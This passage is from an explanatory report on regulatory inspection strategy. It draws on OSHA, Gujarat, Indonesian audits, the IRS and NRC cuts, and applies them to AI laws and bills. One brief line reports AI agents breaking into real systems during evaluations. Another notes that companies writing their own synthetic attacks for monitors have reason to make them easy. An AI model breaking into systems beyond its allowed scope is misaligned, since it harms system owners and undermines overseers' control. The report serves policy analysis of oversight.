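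Separating automated decisions from human ones helps a platform or regulator see where mistakes arise, but the two error rates aren't directly comparable if human reviewers get the harder cases.

Anthropic also publishes a DSA report, but only for the parts of Claude.ai that the law covers, and it notes that the template doesn't always suit a service like Claude. Its worldwide ban figures don't separate automated bans from human ones. If they did, and also showed how many in each group were overturned, outsiders could see whether the extra successful appeals in 2026 came mainly from decisions by software or by staff.

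## How regulators divide inspection effort

A regulator that collects companies' own figures still has to decide where to send inspectors, and it can usually inspect very few sites. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) oversees about 8 million workplaces. Even with help from state agencies, it can visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). AI regulators are too new to have tested different ways of choosing what to inspect, but researchers have run experiments in older fields of regulation.

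### Inspecting dangerous workplaces

From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme that sent inspectors to workplaces with high injury rates. In a typical year, it surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries and put the roughly 3,500 with the highest rates on a target list. If a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on its part of the list, it entered the number it could inspect, and software picked that many at random.

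*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) uses this lottery to compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that OSHA did not inspect, covering 16,141 cases from 2001 to 2010. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. Johnson, Levine and Toffel value the prevented injuries at about $125,000 per inspection, or 35 times the cost of inspecting.

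The true effect may be smaller. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance found only 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). But that analysis was conservative, because OSHA later inspected 24% of the workplaces that the lottery had not selected, which narrowed the gap between the groups. Even at 0.8 fewer injuries, an inspection would return about 12 times its cost.

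Johnson and colleagues then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections under other rules.

| Workplaces that OSHA inspects | Injuries prevented, relative to the actual programme |
|---|---|
| A random selection from the target list (actual programme) | 1.0 |
| Those with the most injuries in the past four years | 1.9 |
| Those where machine learning predicts the most injuries | 2.1 |
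| Those where machine learning predicts the largest benefit from inspection | 2.2 |

Choosing workplaces to inspect by their number of past injuries achieves three quarters of the possible gain. OSHA's list relied on a single year's injury rate, which can be high by chance even at a fairly safe workplace. Using the number of injuries instead of the rate may also have helped, since a large workplace has more injuries to prevent.

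Machine learning supplies the last quarter of the gain, but employers might not understand why OSHA picked them. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, in The Regulatory Review, acknowledges this problem. Conversable Economist suggests using machine learning to measure how much a simple rule misses, then looking for a rule that captures most of the gain and that inspectors can explain.

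These estimates assume that changing the rule would not affect workplaces that OSHA doesn't visit. To test this, Johnson and colleagues compared uninspected workplaces just above and just below the cutoff for the target list. Being above the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by 31 percentage points. But among uninspected workplaces, injuries were no lower above the cutoff than below it.

That is only weak evidence against deterrence, because OSHA didn't tell employers they were on the list until an inspector arrived. The cutoff also changed in most years, so few employers could have known that their chance of inspection had risen.

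### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

The pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, let researchers assign extra inspections at random. The study covered 960 highly polluting plants, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. The 481 plants in the treatment group received about three inspections a year, more than twice the rate for the 479 plants in the comparison group.

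In the study reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), extra inspections assigned to plants at random barely improved compliance. The paper suggests that these inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the ones the regulator chose. In the paper's simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

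If that ratio is right, doubling the number of inspections by adding random ones would double the cost and increase the benefit by only a third. The ratio comes from a model in which the regulator is trying to reduce pollution. An official who used the same freedom to spare friends or collect bribes would get worse results. The effect may also have been weak because the regulator lacked the resources to penalise every violator, which would have limited the benefit of extra inspections of any kind.

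Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, so inspectors' judgment can be much better than random selection and still leave a lot of room for improvement. The study did not compare inspectors' judgment with a formula, so it doesn't conflict with the OSHA result.

OSHA randomly selected workplaces from those that already had high injury rates, while the Gujarat study randomly assigned extra inspections to clean and dirty plants alike. A regulator that wants inspections to be unpredictable and likely to find violations can follow OSHA's method, as long as it also sends a few inspectors to workplaces outside the high-injury group.

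### Auditing village roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested what happens when the overseen party knows an audit is coming. The study covered 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road with a grant of roughly $8,800. Government auditors normally examined about 4% of such projects. In a randomly chosen group of villages, officials learned before construction began that auditors would definitely come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

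To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, checked local prices and asked villagers what the project had paid them. They then compared the real cost with what each village had reported. In villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7% of the spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages with one.

Olken also tried to get villagers to do the checking. Sending hundreds of invitations to each village's accountability meetings raised attendance by about 40%, but had little effect on theft overall. The invitations reduced theft of wages, which workers had a personal reason to prevent, but not theft of materials. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools handed them out. When neighbourhood heads distributed them, the forms seem to have gone mainly to villagers who supported the project.

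An audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468, or $1.40 for every dollar spent. Olken suggests that intermediate audit rates might be more cost-effective but did not test any. If auditing a quarter of the villages achieved half of the reduction, for example, each dollar would prevent twice as much theft.

Almost a fifth of the money was still missing even though every village in the group expected an audit. Auditors found violations in 90% of villages, but most were procedural and very few could have supported a prosecution. Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit, so some of the corruption may have changed form.

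One form of oversight can also weaken another. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the data and found that community monitoring had a large effect in villages without a guaranteed audit and none in villages with one. They argue that people participate less in monitoring when they can rely on auditors. A reanalysis of an old experiment is weaker evidence than the main result, but it gives an AI regulator a reason to check whether employees and outside researchers report fewer problems once official inspections begin.

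The road audits changed behaviour before the auditors arrived, whereas OSHA's target list had no detectable effect on workplaces that inspectors didn't visit. This is most likely because the villages knew they would be audited. A regulator that wants to deter violations should therefore tell companies when their chance of an inspection has gone up.

### Catching tax evasion while measuring it

A regulator that inspects only the most likely violators can't use the results to estimate how common violations are. The US tax agency, the IRS, therefore audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and selects others by risk to recover money.

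*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) looks for a way to use one set of audits both to find unpaid tax and to estimate how much goes unpaid across the population. The study used returns that the IRS had audited at random between 2006 and 2014. Different methods each chose 600 returns a year, and each year's results arrived a year late. A model ranked the returns by how much unpaid tax it predicted an audit would find.

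Their own method groups returns by predicted risk and samples the riskier groups more heavily, but every return has some chance of selection. It then weights each result by the inverse of that chance. Suppose a regulator inspects 10% of 1,000 risky firms and 1% of 9,000 others. If inspectors find 20 violators in the risky group and one in the other, each of the 20 counts as ten violators and the one counts as 100, for an estimated total of 300.

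The weights remove the bias but make the estimate more variable. Finding one more violator among the low-risk firms would raise the estimate from 300 to 400. The table shows the same problem in the tax data. Its last column gives the typical error, √(bias² + standard deviation²), which combines the bias and the random variation.

| How the IRS would choose 600 returns a year | Tax recovered over nine years | Bias in the estimate of unpaid tax | Standard deviation | Typical error |
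|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 14.8% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 18.6% |
| Highest predicted amounts, plus a 10% random sample | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 9.7% |
| Weighted by risk (the researchers' method) | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 31.0% |

Henderson and colleagues prefer their own method because US agencies generally need estimates without systematic bias. That is a good reason for the IRS, which publishes official figures and can average them over several years. But adding a 10% random sample did best for a single estimate of how much is going wrong. It reduced revenue by at most about 5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

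Choosing by risk also reduces audits of honest taxpayers. More than half of the random audits found less than $200 of unpaid tax, compared with 36.5% of the audits chosen for the highest predicted amounts. The simulation assumes that taxpayers don't change their behaviour, so it can't show whether people would learn to avoid filing the kinds of returns that the model ranks highly.

The 10% sample looks like the best of these options for an overseer of AI labs to copy, at least where violations are as common as unpaid tax. Where violations are much rarer, random checks of whether a safeguard is running would be more useful.

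### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. These resident inspectors watch daily operations and can respond quickly when something goes wrong. Specialists from regional offices visit for jobs such as engineering reviews.

Since 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has given every nuclear power plant the same baseline programme of inspections, whatever its record. The NRC grades its findings by colour. Green means very low safety significance, and a worse grade leads to extra inspection hours at that plant.

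The NRC's baseline inspection program took about 2,165 hours per site a year in 2000 and 2,012 before the latest cuts, according to the agency's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). In July 2025, the NRC began telling inspectors to complete only the minimum number of samples for each procedure. It also moved cybersecurity inspections from every two years to every three. In March 2026, the commissioners approved much larger changes. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the total reduction at 38%, including planned cuts to security inspections. That leaves about 1,250 hours per site a year.

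The NRC's staff justify the cuts mainly by pointing to the industry's improved record. The number of events that could have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60% in 25 years. Emergency shutdowns happen about half as often as in the early 2000s, and findings graded worse than green have been about 70% less common since 2015 than in the years before. The shutdown figures are the most convincing, because emergency shutdowns happen whether or not an inspector is there. The number of findings depends on how hard inspectors look and how they grade what they see, and the staff attribute part of the fall to changed thresholds for security.

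A good record also doesn't show how much of the improvement the inspections caused. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the NRC eliminated five procedures under which resident inspectors had found few problems, and moved the most important parts into other procedures. Inspectors may find few problems because the risk is low or because plants prepare for the inspections. The NRC could have tested these explanations by first cutting inspection hours at randomly chosen plants, though serious events are so rare that a clear answer might have taken many years.

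Commissioner Weaver supported the cuts but wrote, in *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, that the NRC could adjust inspections again if safety declined significantly. The NRC would have to notice the decline first, and it will have less early evidence because inspectors will document fewer minor findings under its new screening rules. It will still see emergency shutdowns, but those give a late warning.

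Resident inspectors will also take over some specialist work, which keeps them fully occupied as the baseline shrinks. The commissioners ordered training for this work. NRC instructions reduced the frequency of one 175-hour engineering inspection from every year to every three years. A generalist who is at the plant every day may still miss a design fault that a visiting engineer would recognise.

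The most disputed change is to the mock attacks that test whether a plant's guards could stop terrorists. According to the NRC (2026), its commissioners voted in April 2026 to run security inspections with about half the previous resources. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 plants will lead the mock attacks while the NRC observes. *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, criticises the loss of a programme that Congress required after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

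A mock attack is a seeded test, and a plant that runs its own has a reason to make it easy. AI companies have the same reason when they write synthetic attacks for their own monitors. An observer can reduce this problem but may not notice what the organisers left out.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter in September questioning whether the NRC has properly evaluated the combined effect of its reforms. A cut may be reasonable on its own but still remove a check that another cut relied on. For example, fewer specialist visits matter more if resident inspectors also complete fewer samples.

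### How AI laws divide the work

AI regulators mostly start with what companies report. The European Union's AI Act gives the main role to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through outside experts, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

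Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, agree to write a safety framework for their most capable models and send the AI Office a report on each one. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The AI Office can then focus its own inspections on models whose reports look weak.

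Much like a cascade, this order saves inspection effort, but the company carries out the first stage. Officials may never learn of a risk that appears in neither the company's report nor the outside evaluation. The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, though it also gives a company less reason to search hard for one.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, relies more heavily on companies to report on themselves. Large developers must publish a safety framework, say how they use outside evaluators, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require an outside audit or set up routine inspections.

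New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee AI developers. An office with its own staff is more likely than a prosecutor to notice a report that looks wrong before any harm has occurred.

OSHA's experience suggests that company reports can be reliable if someone checks a sample. Johnson and colleagues note that OSHA audited a random selection of employers' injury reports, could impose large fines for inaccurate ones, and found little misreporting. In Gujarat, by contrast, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who misreported pollution on a large scale. A regulator of AI companies could copy OSHA by asking for the data behind a few randomly chosen statements in each company's safety report.

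The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, began as technical organisations that test models with companies' cooperation. Neither received legal power to compel access. Voluntary testing can still find serious problems, such as the attacks on real targets that the British institute reported, but a company that expects bad results can refuse or delay access.

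Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do much of the inspection, because governments may lack the expertise and can't always act quickly. They propose accrediting auditors, making them disclose financial ties, and requiring a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it has audited. Governments could create demand by making audits a condition of public contracts. This would increase capacity faster than hiring officials, but private auditors can't order a company to stop, so a regulator would still have to act on their findings.

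### Three proposals in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals for regulating the most capable AI in the United States. None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones, and would leave stricter state laws in place.

Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. This lets officials adapt as the technology changes, which helps when nobody knows which standards would work. It also makes inspection harder, because an inspector can't easily fail a company without a rule to measure it against.

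Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The regulator would have to check every such model, including those from companies with good records, and its workload would depend on how often companies released models. If ten companies each released four models a year and each review took two evaluators six weeks, the reviews would take 480 weeks of work, or about ten full-time staff. During a rush of releases, the regulator would have to delay safe models or shorten its reviews.

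Approval before release would also have missed much of what has gone wrong. Agents broke into real systems during evaluations, and contractors used models without filters for eleven months. A one-off review of a model can't reveal how a company will configure its systems later.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

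Two full-time evaluators at $80 an hour would cost about $320,000 a year, roughly a tenth of the hypothetical lab's oversight budget. If they spent half their time reading transcripts, at half an hour per transcript, they would read 80 a week, compared with the 50 or so that Anthropic's researchers have been reading. They could probably do more good by checking coverage, if they had the right to send test messages to every platform.

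Inspectors who stay in one place for years may become too friendly with the people they oversee. Olken raises a similar concern about auditors who visit the same villages repeatedly, and suggests rotating them. AI companies could also offer evaluators much higher salaries than the government does, which might make evaluators reluctant to offend a future employer. Rotation and a waiting period before evaluators can join AI companies would help with both problems, but regulators would lose people who have just learned how a company's systems work.

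The nuclear model also fits AI companies imperfectly. American reactors change slowly, and the NRC has had decades to learn which procedures find faults, but an AI company may replace its main model several times a year. Resident evaluators would need freedom to choose their own checks, along with a short list of tests required at every company so that results can be compared.

### Pricing oversight by risk

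Canada's federal government decides how much checking an automated system needs by scoring the system and its possible effects. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department that wants to automate decisions about people first answers a questionnaire, and the score places the system in one of four levels. Software may make the decision alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Level IV also requires stricter review and approval.

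The rules cover only the government's own use of software, but a regulator could set inspection hours for AI developers in the same way. A company would know in advance how much more oversight a riskier system would bring, and the regulator wouldn't have to justify each inspection separately. The OSHA results suggest that sorting by risk alone loses little of the benefit of inspections, since choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries did almost as well as choosing those where inspections would help most.

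Thresholds create an incentive to score just below them. In Canada, a department that has taken enough precautions gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. A system that scores 55% falls in level III, but the reduction moves it to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Rewarding precautions makes sense if they work, but the department itself judges whether it has taken them, because it fills in its own questionnaire.

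A regulator that uses scores to allocate inspections could discourage manipulation by rescoring a random sample of systems, with extra checks on those just below a threshold. It could also increase oversight gradually, for example by adding 20 inspection hours for each extra point, so that a company would gain very little by lowering its score by one point.
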